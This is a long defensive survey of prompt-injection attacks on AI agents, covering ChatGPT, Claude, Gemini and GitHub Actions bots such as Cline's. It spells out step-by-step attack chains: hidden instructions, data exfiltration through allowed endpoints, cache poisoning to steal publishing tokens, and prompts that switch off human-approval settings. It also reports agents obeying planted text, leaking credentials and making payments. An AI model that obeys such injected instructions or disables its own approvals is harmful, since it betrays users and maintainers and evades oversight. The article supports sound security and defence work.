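This extends a web attack called cross-site request forgery, in which a link or page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. Such a request usually performs one unwanted action, but here it created an agent that could perform many more. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes Zenity's follow-up tests, in which the agent mapped an organisation's staff and projects, found database credentials in Slack, and sent colleagues a link to a fake login page from the victim's Teams account.

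AgentForger shows a weakness in how developers might apply the Rule of Two. An Outlook agent can have all three properties, and OpenAI had included the human approval that Meta recommends in such cases. But the prompt that created the agent could also turn off the approval. Approval works as a safeguard only if the text it guards against cannot change the setting.

Zenity submitted its report on 4 June, and OpenAI accepted it on 5 June and fixed the flaw on 8 June. According to The Decoder, OpenAI removed the part of the address that carried the prompt. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports no detected abuse. The fix closed this way in, but neither Zenity nor The Decoder reports whether the builder can still turn off approvals in response to a prompt. The forged agent had valid credentials throughout, and in August OpenAI's *Agent security in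 the enterprise* (2026) advised companies that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised.

### A pre-filled prompt, an upload and a redirect

*Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026) describes a similar chain in Anthropic's Claude.ai that worked without any connectors. Luz leads research at Oasis Security, which sells software for managing what agents and other programs can access.

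Claude.ai let a link open a new chat with text already in the prompt box. This seemed safe because the user could read the text before pressing Enter. But the box didn't display certain HTML tags, and Claude received the tags and any text inside them. A user could therefore see a request to summarise the news and unknowingly send a second set of instructions with it.

Claude could also run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that could contact only a short list of addresses. The list included Anthropic's programming interface, which legitimate code might need, but which PromptArmor had exploited two months earlier in its attack on Claude Cowork. Luz first considered having Claude send the stolen text as a prompt under the attacker's account key, but account holders can't read back prompts sent with their keys. Uploading the text as a file to the attacker's account worked, as it had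 with Cowork, and she could then ask Claude to read the file to her.

The remaining feature, a redirect on Anthropic's claude.com site, helped the attacker find victims. It forwarded visitors to whatever address followed it in the link. Google requires the address displayed in an ad to match the domain of the actual link, a safeguard that works only if the site controls where its links lead. An attacker could buy an ad that displayed claude.com and sent people to the prepared chat. Google's tools would also let her target the ad at particular email addresses.

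When these features were combined, someone who searched for Claude could end up in a chat that sent one of her past conversations to a stranger. The hidden instructions appeared in the chat after she pressed Enter, but by then Claude had started to act on them.

Anthropic fixed the hidden-text flaw before Oasis published the report. In *Claudy Day*, a summary updated on 27 May, Luz (2026) still described the other two flaws as "being addressed". Oasis Security's *PromptFiction*, a later, undated report, says that Anthropic has since addressed the use of the redirect to deliver the attack. The attack in *PromptFiction* reuses the upload route, and the report doesn't mention a fix for that route.

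The later report also shows that a safe feature can become unsafe when a company copies it to another product. Claude's desktop app accepted the same kind of link, but it submitted the prompt without waiting for the user to press Enter. An attacker could hide instructions by making the prompt so long that the app collapsed most of it. If the user had also installed Anthropic's extension for reading and writing local files, the attacker could instruct Claude to wait until she asked for a program, then add code that connected to the attacker's machine. She would probably approve writing the file because she had asked for it.

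Anthropic fixed the automatic submission in version 1.1.2321 of the app. Another researcher had reported the same flaw independently.

A reviewer looking for the trifecta would have noticed that Claude.ai held private conversations and could upload files, but might well have missed the untrusted text, because it arrived in the prompt box, where developers expect the user's own words. AgentForger's prompt also arrived as a user's request. A reviewer should count the prompt box as a source of untrusted text if a link can fill it.

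### A click from another extension

In Claude for Chrome, the attacker's software forged the user's action instead of her words. This browser extension lets Claude work in websites where the user is signed in. On claude.ai, clicking a particular button opens a side panel with one of nine ready-made tasks, including some for Gmail, Google Docs and Google Calendar.

Claude for Chrome assumed that a click on the button came from the user. But other browser extensions can change web pages, for example to block advertisements, and such an extension can add the button and generate a click on it. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome didn't check the mark. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, demonstrated the forged click with six lines of code.

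The Hacker News (2026) reports that in the default mode, the user has to approve the task before Claude reads anything. This protects her only if she realises that she didn't start the task. If she has turned on "Act without asking", the task runs without her approval. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with "Act without asking" turned on.

Those scores may overstate the risk of email theft. The attacker can choose only among Anthropic's nine tasks and can't add an instruction to send the results anywhere. The Hacker News doesn't describe a way for the email's contents to reach the other extension. Unwanted changes are the clearer risk. According to TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'*, the Gmail task finds promotional messages and clicks their unsubscribe links, and another task can modify sales records in Salesforce. The trifecta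 wouldn't cover that kind of harm, but Meta's rule at least includes the ability to change state.

Anthropic had introduced the limit of nine tasks in response to an earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed. LayerX, another security company, had found that other extensions could send Claude any prompt. LayerX also got past Claude's requests for confirmation by repeatedly sending a message of agreement, which the system accepted without tying it to a particular action. After the limit was introduced, other extensions could no longer write the prompt but could still start a task. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* describes the change as restricting what could be asked without restricting who could ask it.

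A still earlier flaw, ShadowPrompt, is perhaps the clearest example of two features that were safe separately. The extension accepted messages from any subdomain of claude.ai, assuming Anthropic controlled them all. Koi found that one subdomain hosted another company's CAPTCHA software, which checks whether a visitor is human. An old version, still online, had a flaw that let an outsider run a script on that subdomain. Borah (2026) explains in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* that neither fault mattered alone, but together they let any website send prompts to Claude as if the user had typed them. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.41.

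On 21 May 2026, Manifold reported the forged click and a setting in the side panel's address that turns off permission checks. Anthropic closed the click report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. It classed the report about the setting as informational because only the extension itself can create that address. This describes the current risk fairly, and The Hacker News agrees that there is no direct remote attack. But if a new feature let a less trusted program supply the address, a forged task could run without approval even for cautious users.

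The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80 of the extension and confirmed that both flaws remained. It found no patch as of 14 July. Borah, who works for a company that sells agent security, wrote in September that ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed were closed, but didn't mention Manifold's forged click.

### Logs and search history as prompts

Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes attacks on Google's Gemini that began in records few people would think of as input, rather than in the prompt box, where people expect instructions. The title refers to three flaws in three Gemini features, not to Willison's combination.

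| Feature | Assumption behind it | How the attacker used it | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Assist, which explains server logs | A log only records events | Put instructions in a web request, which the server then logged | Stopped displaying links in log summaries |
| Search personalisation | The user made the searches in her history | Used a malicious website to add searches to it | Rolled back the vulnerable model |
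| Browsing tool | Filtering the displayed answer stops leaks | Had Gemini request an address containing private data | Blocked such leaks in indirect prompt injections |

When a browser requests a page, it sends a short description of itself, called the user agent, which servers routinely record. Anyone can falsify this description. Tenable's researchers put instructions in the user agent of a request to a test server on Google Cloud. When a user later asked Gemini to explain the log entry, the explanation included the attacker's phishing link. The instructions were in a part of the screen that stayed collapsed unless the user opened it.

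Logging strangers' requests is harmless if engineers read the log as a record, and a feature that explains logs is useful because logs are hard to read. Together, they let someone with no account write into the context of an assistant that also had permission to list the company's cloud resources. Tenable suggests that an attacker could probably have used that access to put sensitive details in a link, but did not demonstrate this. Google's change removes the link, but wouldn't by itself stop a planted log entry from giving an engineer a false explanation of a fault.

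The search-history attack required the victim to visit a malicious website. A script on the site started Google searches containing instructions for Gemini, then stopped her browser from leaving the page. The searches still appeared in her history, where Gemini later read them as information about her interests. In the demonstration, the instructions made Gemini produce a link containing saved personal information, which leaked if she clicked the link. Long searches didn't work, so the researchers split the instructions across several searches and repeated them to make the attack more reliable.

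Google had already restricted links and images in Gemini's answers, but the browsing tool could send data out while Gemini was still preparing its answer, without the user clicking anything. Gemini refused a plain request to send saved information to an outside site, but complied when the researchers imitated the form of its internal tool calls. They had learned that form from a feature meant to show users Gemini's reasoning.

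Google fixed all three flaws before Tenable published them.

### Two text fields in one shop

In July 2026, Rein Security reported that a major retailer's shopping assistant filtered text differently depending on where users typed it. Rein examined the assistant through the retailer's mobile app, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*. The chat box had a filter meant to keep conversations on shopping. The ordinary search field had weaker filtering, and Rein says text entered there could bypass the chat filter and reach the assistant.

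Each decision is understandable. People can type anything into a chat box, so the retailer filtered it. A product search normally looks up words in a catalogue, where an instruction would return no results. But an instruction can have an effect if the search field also supplies text to a model with tools. The assistant could also fetch outside websites to compare products, which gave an attacker a second way to supply text.

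Rein says it used these routes to get parts of the assistant's hidden prompt and details of its tools, and eventually to run code on the system behind it. If so, this was far more serious than getting a shopping assistant to discuss unrelated topics. Rein also lists exposed Google Maps keys as the fifth stage of the attack, but the keys came from the app's network traffic and seem to be a separate fault.

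All of this is Rein's own account, and SecurityInfoWatch includes no response from the retailer. Rein withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons, so outsiders can't check the findings. Rein set out to show that filters around a model are insufficient, and it recommends monitoring what agents do as they run. The inconsistency between the two fields is plausible, and other developers can easily look for it in their own products, but the claim about running code needs better evidence. Rein says it told the retailer about the flaws on 13 March 2026 and that they were still there on 16 July.

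## Build and release systems that act on model output

Anyone with a free account on GitHub, the code-hosting site, can file a bug report on a public software project, much as anyone can type in the retailer's search box. GitHub calls these reports issues. Many projects now use a model to read new issues, and the model often runs inside the same system that builds and publishes the software.

### How a bug report reaches a model

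A build system runs a project's routine jobs automatically. In GitHub's version, GitHub Actions, a developer writes a file called a workflow, which lists the steps to run and the event that starts them, such as a new issue, a proposed code change or a scheduled time. One workflow might test each change, while another might build the finished program and upload it to npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages.

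The job that uploads the program needs a credential to publish under the project's name. Projects have traditionally stored a long-lived token in the build system so that releases can go out without anyone typing a password. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes a newer method, trusted publishing, which npm has offered since July 2025. The maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow may publish a package, and each run of that workflow gets a credential that expires within minutes. With either method, an attacker whose code runs inside the release job can publish as the project.

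Maintainers began using models because they had too many issues and proposed changes to handle, according to Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, a report from Aikido Security, which sells code-scanning tools. The models label issues, summarise long threads, suggest fixes and draft release notes. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* found such tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in thousands of public workflows. A typical workflow pastes the issue's title and body into a prompt and uses the model's output as a label, a comment, an edited file or a shell command.

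### PromptPwnd

Aikido published its findings in December 2025. Its main example was the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, where a Gemini model sorted new issues. The workflow passed each issue's text through environment variables, named values that a program can read. This standard precaution stops a shell from running the text as a command, but the text still reaches the model's prompt.

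Google had given the model only four commands, which let it print text and view, edit or comment on issues. But the model also had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could change both issues and proposed code. Aikido's test issue described a broken login button, then added instructions that looked like part of the project's own guidance for Gemini. The model followed them and used the edit command, which accepted any text, to copy the Gemini key and the GitHub token into the issue. On a public repository, anyone could have read them there.

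Aikido ran this test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, and Google fixed the flaw within four days of the report. Daelman describes no changes to the other tools he examined, because their risky settings were already off by default. Anthropic's Claude Code action and OpenAI's Codex action normally ignore people who lack permission to change the repository. A developer can turn that check off, though for Codex a second safeguard must also be off before the workflow is vulnerable. With the check off in Claude Code, Aikido could almost always leak a privileged GitHub token. This worked even when the workflow left the issue's text out of the prompt, because Claude used its tools to read the issue.

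Aikido says the flaw affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. It doesn't name them, and it says only some of the workflows it found have confirmed exploit paths, so it's unclear how many of the five it could have attacked. Google's is the only case it describes in detail.

*Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a flaw, made public in June 2026, in the check on who can start a workflow. The check let through GitHub Apps, which are programs with their own GitHub identities, so an attacker could create one and use it to file an issue. Instructions in the issue, disguised as error messages, led Claude to reveal credentials that could give the attacker write access to the action's source code. Thousands of other repositories load that code when their workflows run.

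### Cline's issue-sorting bot

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose makers report five million installations. On 21 December 2025 they added a workflow in which Claude analysed and answered new issues. They turned off the check on who could start the workflow and gave Claude shell access. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), and *Post-mortem*, by Cline's Rizwan (2026), give largely the same account of how an attacker could exploit this.

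Cline's developers had limited the workflow's permissions on GitHub. It could read the code and write to issues but not change the code, and it had no publishing tokens. However, it shared a cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. A cache stores files such as downloaded libraries so that later jobs can reuse them. Each entry has a label, and a job loads whichever entry has the label it needs.

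1. An attacker opens an issue whose title looks like an error message and tells Claude to install a helper package before continuing.
2. Claude runs the installation command. The package contains a script that runs automatically during installation, so the attacker's code starts before Claude could inspect it.
3. The code fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, and GitHub deletes older entries to make room.
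4. The code saves altered libraries under the labels that the nightly job will look for.
5. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly job loads the altered libraries. The attacker's code now runs in a job that holds the publishing tokens, and copies them.

The third step had become much easier a month before Cline added the bot. GitHub used to clear an overfull cache only once every 24 hours, but from 20 November it did so immediately, which let an attacker replace the entries within minutes, during a single run of the bot. Neither GitHub's storage policy nor Cline's decision to speed up its nightly builds was related to language models.

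Anyone with the stolen tokens could also publish Cline's regular releases. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tied tokens to the publisher, and npm tied them to the package, which nightly and regular versions shared. Cline told Khan that its regular release process required a maintainer's approval, but a token holder could bypass that process.

### The unauthorised release

Khan tested the first two steps on a copy of the repository, using his own Anthropic key. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command every time, though he doesn't say how many attempts he made. He worked out the remaining steps from Cline's workflow files and from his experience with Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool he had written and used in earlier disclosures. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he says he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository.

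A partial test leaves some doubt about whether the whole chain would work. *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in build systems, argues that an attack's success in a real pipeline depends on details that simulations leave out, such as the sandbox, the network rules and the permissions of each token. Later events suggest that no such detail blocked the chain in Cline's pipeline.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach Cline several more times, but Cline didn't act until he published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. By then someone else had probably attacked the cache. Several nightly jobs had failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way characteristic of Cacheract. The day after publication, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold working Cline credentials. Khan told Cline,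 which replied that it had revoked every token.

It had in fact deleted the wrong npm token. The page it checked showed no active tokens because the exposed one wasn't listed there. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only changes were a new version number and a script that installed the OpenClaw agent software on the user's computer.

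Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the correct token. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Fewer people were affected than that if automated systems fetched some of the copies. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to the same article. Plate (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, considered the overall impact low. OpenClaw isn't malicious, and the script installed it without starting its background service, but whoever held the token could just as easily have installed malware.

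The bot was vulnerable and an outsider used a real Cline token, but it is less certain that the first led to the second. Khan calls the bot the most obvious way into the cache but says he doesn't know that the intruder used it, and Rizwan doesn't say how the person who published the package got the token. The cache tampering, the anonymous email and the type of token are all consistent with prompt injection, so it is the most likely explanation. If so, removing the bot when Khan first reported the vulnerability would have closed this route a month before the suspicious failures began.

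Cline's later changes addressed most of the attack chain. It stopped using AI to sort issues, stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials, and replaced its npm tokens with trusted publishing. It now also tests that an old credential no longer works. Rizwan writes that letting a model use a shell while it reads strangers' text amounts to giving every GitHub user shell access.

### Files that control permissions

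Cline's bot could run shell commands from the start. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot normally had to ask before running a command, but it could turn off that requirement itself. Johann Rehberger disclosed this flaw, CVE-2025-53773, in August 2025 as part of a month of daily reports. Willison (2025) records in *The Summer of Johann* that the reports had covered ten tools or groups of tools by mid-month.

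Copilot in the editor Visual Studio Code could write to a project's files without asking the user. One of those files held the project's editor settings, including one that automatically approved all of Copilot's actions. An attacker could plant an instruction in source code or a web page telling Copilot to turn on that setting and then run a command, which would run without the user's approval. Microsoft released a fix.

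If another program acts on a project file as soon as it changes, the user's chance to review the edit later doesn't make editing the file safer than running a command, though a developer might reasonably have assumed it did. The AgentForger attack turned off approvals in a similar way.

Attackers have used similar files in the wild. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that two waves of self-spreading malware in May and June 2026 exploited the configuration files of coding assistants, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor. The first wave compromised more than 170 packages. The worms were ordinary malware that used the configuration files to keep running on a developer's machine.

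Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes a September 2026 attack by someone who already had access to a maintainer's account. The attacker edited a release workflow file so that any change to the main branch would publish a new version, then released a malicious package that was the latest version for about 36 minutes. A coding agent with permission to change that branch could make the same edit if it followed a planted instruction.

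The malicious package also carried a valid provenance record, because the project's real build system had built the package. CloudSEK, a security company that investigated, said that "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest". Cline's move to trusted publishing therefore removes a token that someone could steal, but wouldn't by itself protect a release job that had loaded altered files.

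### Attacks with and without a model

An attack on TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, shows this limit. In May 2026 an attacker submitted a proposed code change containing a script, and the build system ran the script without a maintainer's approval. *The TanStack Supply Chain Attack* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that the script put altered files in the cache, and a release job loaded them eight hours later. The attacker's code then took the job's short-lived identity token from memory and used it to publish packages. No model took part, but the route from the cache to the registry was much the same as in Khan's account of Cline.

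An attack on 1 September 2026 also did not need a model. Someone posted at least 83 issues, comments and proposed changes to 61 public repositories, mostly within 43 minutes. Owen (2026) reports in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* that each contained a hidden shell command, which would run only if a workflow pasted the text directly into shell code. Radware found evidence that the command ran in two cases. The environment variables in Google's workflow would have blocked this attack.

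| Case | How the attacker's text or code got in | Model involved? | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, 2025 | Issue text | Yes | Test secrets leaked on a private copy |
| Cline, February 2026 | Probably an issue title | Probably | Unauthorised package, about 4,000 downloads |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Proposed code change | No | Malicious packages published |
| 61 repositories, September 2026 | Issues, comments and proposed changes | No | Evidence that commands ran in two cases |
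| GHAPPIER, September 2026 | Compromised maintainer account | No | Malicious package published |
| Codex, November 2026 | Issue text | Yes | Researchers' demonstration |

The last case closely resembles Cline's. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) describes an attack on the bot that labelled issues for OpenAI's coding agent. Worty and Madder work for Depi, which sells software supply-chain security. They planted instructions that ran code inside the agent's sandbox, then escaped the sandbox, read secrets from memory and poisoned the cache. They say this gave them control over what OpenAI could publish as its official npm package, though elsewhere they call it a "potential path" to compromising the package. OpenAI allowed them to disclose the flaw.

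The sandbox made the Codex attack harder than the Cline one, but a leading AI company was still using the same underlying arrangement after the Cline incident showed its dangers. According to the software company Tenki, independent researcher Aonan Guan also got prompt injections to work against the official GitHub actions of all three major providers.

### Evidence of criminal use

Criminals plant instructions for models, but the evidence from outside build systems mostly shows crude attempts. Google searched for such instructions in an archive of the public web that collects two to three billion pages a month. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that malicious examples rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google also found pranks and harmless requests, such as asking a model to write like a bird. The security company Forcepoint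 did a separate search. Neither company found sophisticated coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some of the people planting instructions shared tools.

One of the ten prompt injection payloads that Forcepoint published was meant to make an agent delete files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* quotes the company as saying that a coding assistant or an automated code reviewer in a build system could encounter this payload while researching a task. Another payload contained complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. These examples show what the payloads' writers wanted, but not whether any agent complied.

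The security company Zscaler found a website that offered a fake Python library and contained hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. In Zscaler's tests, four of 26 models paid, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that no payment matched the amount the site requested. There is therefore no sign that the site had tricked a real user's agent.

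Criminals are also discussing and selling tools for such attacks. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that the security company Proofpoint found them sold by subscription on closed forums. Bitsight, another security company, counted mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP on 16 underground forums. These mentions rose 67% between February and August 2026, while AI-related discussion as a whole grew 45%, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026). This is weak evidence about attacks, since forum members could be discussing agents for other reasons, including using them to scan for ordinary flaws.

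Attackers may see little need for prompt injection while a stolen account or a badly written workflow gives them the same access more reliably. Successful injections could also be going unnoticed. Khan spotted the tampering in Cline's cache because the altered files made the nightly jobs fail. He says tampering causes such failures only when it is faulty or incompatible with the build system, so a cleaner attack would not have disrupted the jobs.

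## Checking output at a single hand-off

Cline closed most of the attack route by changing individual hand-offs. Developers can add many other checks at a hand-off. Some inspect or rewrite what passes through, while others limit what the receiver can do with it.

### Encoding for the receiver

Encoding rewrites text, without rejecting any of it, so that the receiving program treats it all as data. Suppose a model's output includes a caterer's name, O'Neill & Sons <Leeds>. Its punctuation has special meanings in several kinds of software, so the sending program must encode the name differently for each receiver.

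| Receiver | The name after encoding | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| HTML page | `O'Neill &amp; Sons &lt;Leeds&gt;` | The browser reads `<Leeds>` as a tag |
| SQL query | `'O''Neill & Sons <Leeds>'` | The apostrophe ends the text early |
| Shell command | `'O'\''Neill & Sons <Leeds>'` | The shell acts on the `&` and the `<` |

Developers rarely need to do the last two by hand. A parameterised query handles the SQL case, and most programming languages can start another program with a list of arguments, without using a shell. That program may still treat an argument as one of its own options, as happened in the malware experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues.

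OWASP recommends choosing the encoding according to where the output will be used. A program that encodes text once, when saving it, has the wrong encoding if the text is later used somewhere that needs a different one. For example, HTML encoding turns an ampersand into `&amp;`, which contains two characters, `&` and `;`, that a shell treats as the end of a command.

Encoding can't help when the receiver is meant to receive commands, as with a chatbot that writes SQL. It also causes problems on a chat page that displays links and images. Users see raw markup if the page encodes everything, but if it allows images, the image URLs can carry private data.

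### An invoice in valid JSON

Suppose a company has a model read the invoices that arrive by email. The model returns the payee and the amount as JSON, a text format for named values, and a payment program acts on the result. An attacker sends a copy of a real caterer's invoice with her own bank account number on it. The model returns this:

```
{
  "payee": "Northfield Catering",
  "account": "40718823",
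  "amount": 1840.00
}
```

The payment program compares the record with a schema, which lists the permitted fields and the type and range of each. This schema requires exactly these three fields, with eight digits for the account and an amount between 0 and 5,000. The program would reject a record with an extra field, words in place of the amount, or a bill for £50,000. It accepts the attacker's record because every field has the right form, and nothing in the record shows who chose the account number. A more accurate model would have returned the same record, because this one read the invoice correctly.

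*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that uses a stricter schema. One model reads the untrusted text and may pass on only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. A second model, which chooses the actions, never receives free text from the first. Lists have to be short, because a long list of numbers could encode a message.

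One test used a shopping agent that considers customer reviews. The reading model scored each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supported the product and, separately, on how relevant it was. The shopping agent saw only the median scores and the number of reviews, so an instruction planted in a review could not reach it. Attacks succeeded 0% of the time in this test and in two others, on scheduling meetings and fixing software bugs.

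A dishonest review can still receive a 10. Jacob and colleagues say that their defence does not cover false or misleading data. Taking the median score limits the effect of one bad review, but a company has only one copy of each invoice, and the attacker's account number is a valid number.

The fixed list is more useful here if the company supplies it. The company keeps a list of approved suppliers with bank details that its staff have confirmed. The payment program can look up Northfield Catering on that list and compare the account numbers.

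| Check | Result for the attacker's invoice |
|---|---|
| Is it valid JSON? | Passes |
| Does it fit the schema? | Passes |
| Does the text contain planted instructions? | Passes, because there are none |
| Does the amount match an order? | Passes if she copied an unpaid invoice |
| Does the account match the supplier's confirmed details? | Fails |

The last check works because it relies on information the attacker couldn't write. It would stop working if the same model could update supplier records from emails, since the attacker could email new bank details before sending the invoice. Staff should confirm such changes by calling a number they already have. Even then, the check won't catch a genuine supplier who overcharges, and it delays the first payment to every new supplier.

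### Lists of allowed actions

The list of suppliers is an allow-list: the program accepts what is on it and rejects everything else. Developers also use allow-lists for commands, recipients and web addresses. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement for agents, in which the program blocks actions on a forbidden list, runs those on an allowed list, and asks a person about the rest. The developer sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they are reversible.

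Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, conclude that restricting an agent's actions gives strong guarantees but makes the agent less flexible. They add that it is hard to anticipate every kind of unsafe action. This is a bigger problem for lists of forbidden actions than for lists of allowed ones, because an attack can get through unnoticed if the developer leaves an action off a forbidden list, whereas a gap in an allowed list stops a user from finishing a task, and the user complains.

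An entry on an allowed list can also permit more than its author realised. Data has leaked through allowed web domains when services on them forwarded or stored it. A rule that lets an agent run any Python program lets it do almost anything, because a Python program can start other programs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active terminal users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python. Claude Code now ignores such broad rules in auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most approval prompts.

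### Limiting the receiver's rights

Suppose a shop's chatbot answers customers' questions about their orders by writing SQL. The developer could have each query checked before it runs. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tests a design in which a second model reads the query, the user's identity and the access policy, then decides whether the query may run. That model has to work out what the query would reveal, however strangely the first model wrote it. If it wrongly approves a query, the database returns data the customer isn't allowed to see.

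The developer could instead limit what the database will do. Each customer gets a separate database login that can read the orders table but not change it. A rule in PostgreSQL then restricts which rows the login can see:

```
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
  FOR SELECT USING (customer = current_user);
```

The database applies this condition to every query on the table. If the model writes `SELECT * FROM orders` while answering Alice, the database returns only Alice's orders. If a planted instruction makes the model write a deletion, the database rejects it. These protections work whether the model misunderstood Alice or followed an attacker's instructions.

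Limiting the receiver's rights is often more effective than inspecting the text, because there are endless ways to write a harmful query and an inspector has to recognise all of them. The rows that a user such as Alice may read are a definite set, which the developer can describe in one line. For much the same reason, David C recommends using ordinary software to restrict a model's tools.

The condition must depend on something the model's SQL can't change. Some applications use one login for everyone and keep the customer's identity in a session variable, which a query may be able to overwrite. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a system that sets its database connection to read-only, and rightly calls this strictly more reliable than instructions in a prompt. A login without permission to write is safer still, because PostgreSQL can let a session change its own read-only setting. The system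 also returns at most 50 rows by default, which limits the size of a leak but doesn't restrict whose data it can contain.

Permissions on whole tables wouldn't be enough. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) counts a request as allowed if

Perm(*Y*\*) ⊆ Π*ᵣ*

where *Y*\* is a correct query for the request, Perm(*Y*\*) is the set of permissions it needs, and Π*ᵣ* is the set of permissions that role *r* has. These permissions cover tables, columns and operations. A query for Alice's orders and a query for Bob's need the same table, columns and operation, so this test can't tell them apart.

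Row-level rules have drawbacks too. Someone has to manage a login for every customer. The database also gives no warning when it hides rows. If Alice asks how many orders the shop received last week, the database counts only hers, and the model may report that number as the shop's total. The rule also doesn't protect Alice's own orders from leaking through an image in the chatbot's answer.

This principle, called least privilege, is harder to apply to an agent that does many kinds of work. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent typically has access to all its tools, including those its current task doesn't require. Developers can't write a policy for every task in advance, and the user who sets the task may know nothing about security.

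Leaving the decision to the model hasn't worked well. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) ran 500 attacks on each of four models in each of two agent designs. Attacks generally succeeded less often when the agent planned its work first, but the paper still calls the success rates high. Imposing limits from outside the model can make agents less useful. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an earlier system, IsolateGPT, reduced task success by up to 34% and had a false-alarm rate of up to 20% on tasks that needed several tools. The paper's own system, SEAgent, completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent, though its designers ran the comparison.

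A sandbox limits code's rights in the same way. It runs any program but blocks access to files and networks outside a set boundary, so malicious code can't read the user's other documents. It doesn't protect anything inside the boundary, and each permitted exit is a possible leak. For example, Claude.ai's sandbox could contact Anthropic's API, and researchers used that connection to steal data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

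### What people approve

A sandbox can also reduce how often an agent asks for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes coding agents, including Codex, that act freely inside the sandbox and ask only when an action would cross its boundary. People approve nearly everything when an agent asks constantly, so they probably make better decisions when it asks less often.

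Anthropic reports in one article that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in another that they accept 97%. Most of these requests are presumably harmless, so the high rates don't prove that users are careless. Better evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment in which testers rejected 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than usual. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against taking repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver.

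User review can fail when users turn on automatic approval or when the prompt doesn't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that file contains.

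Plainer prompts may help, but the evidence is indirect. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount.

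People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. But the tasks, the people and the number of prompts all differed, so the plain wording may not be the reason. People spent 142 seconds on approvals, or about eight seconds per action. They allowed 88% of the assistant's attempts to call the airport, but only 35% of its attempts to read private messages. No attacker was involved, and some of the unrequested actions were arguably helpful.

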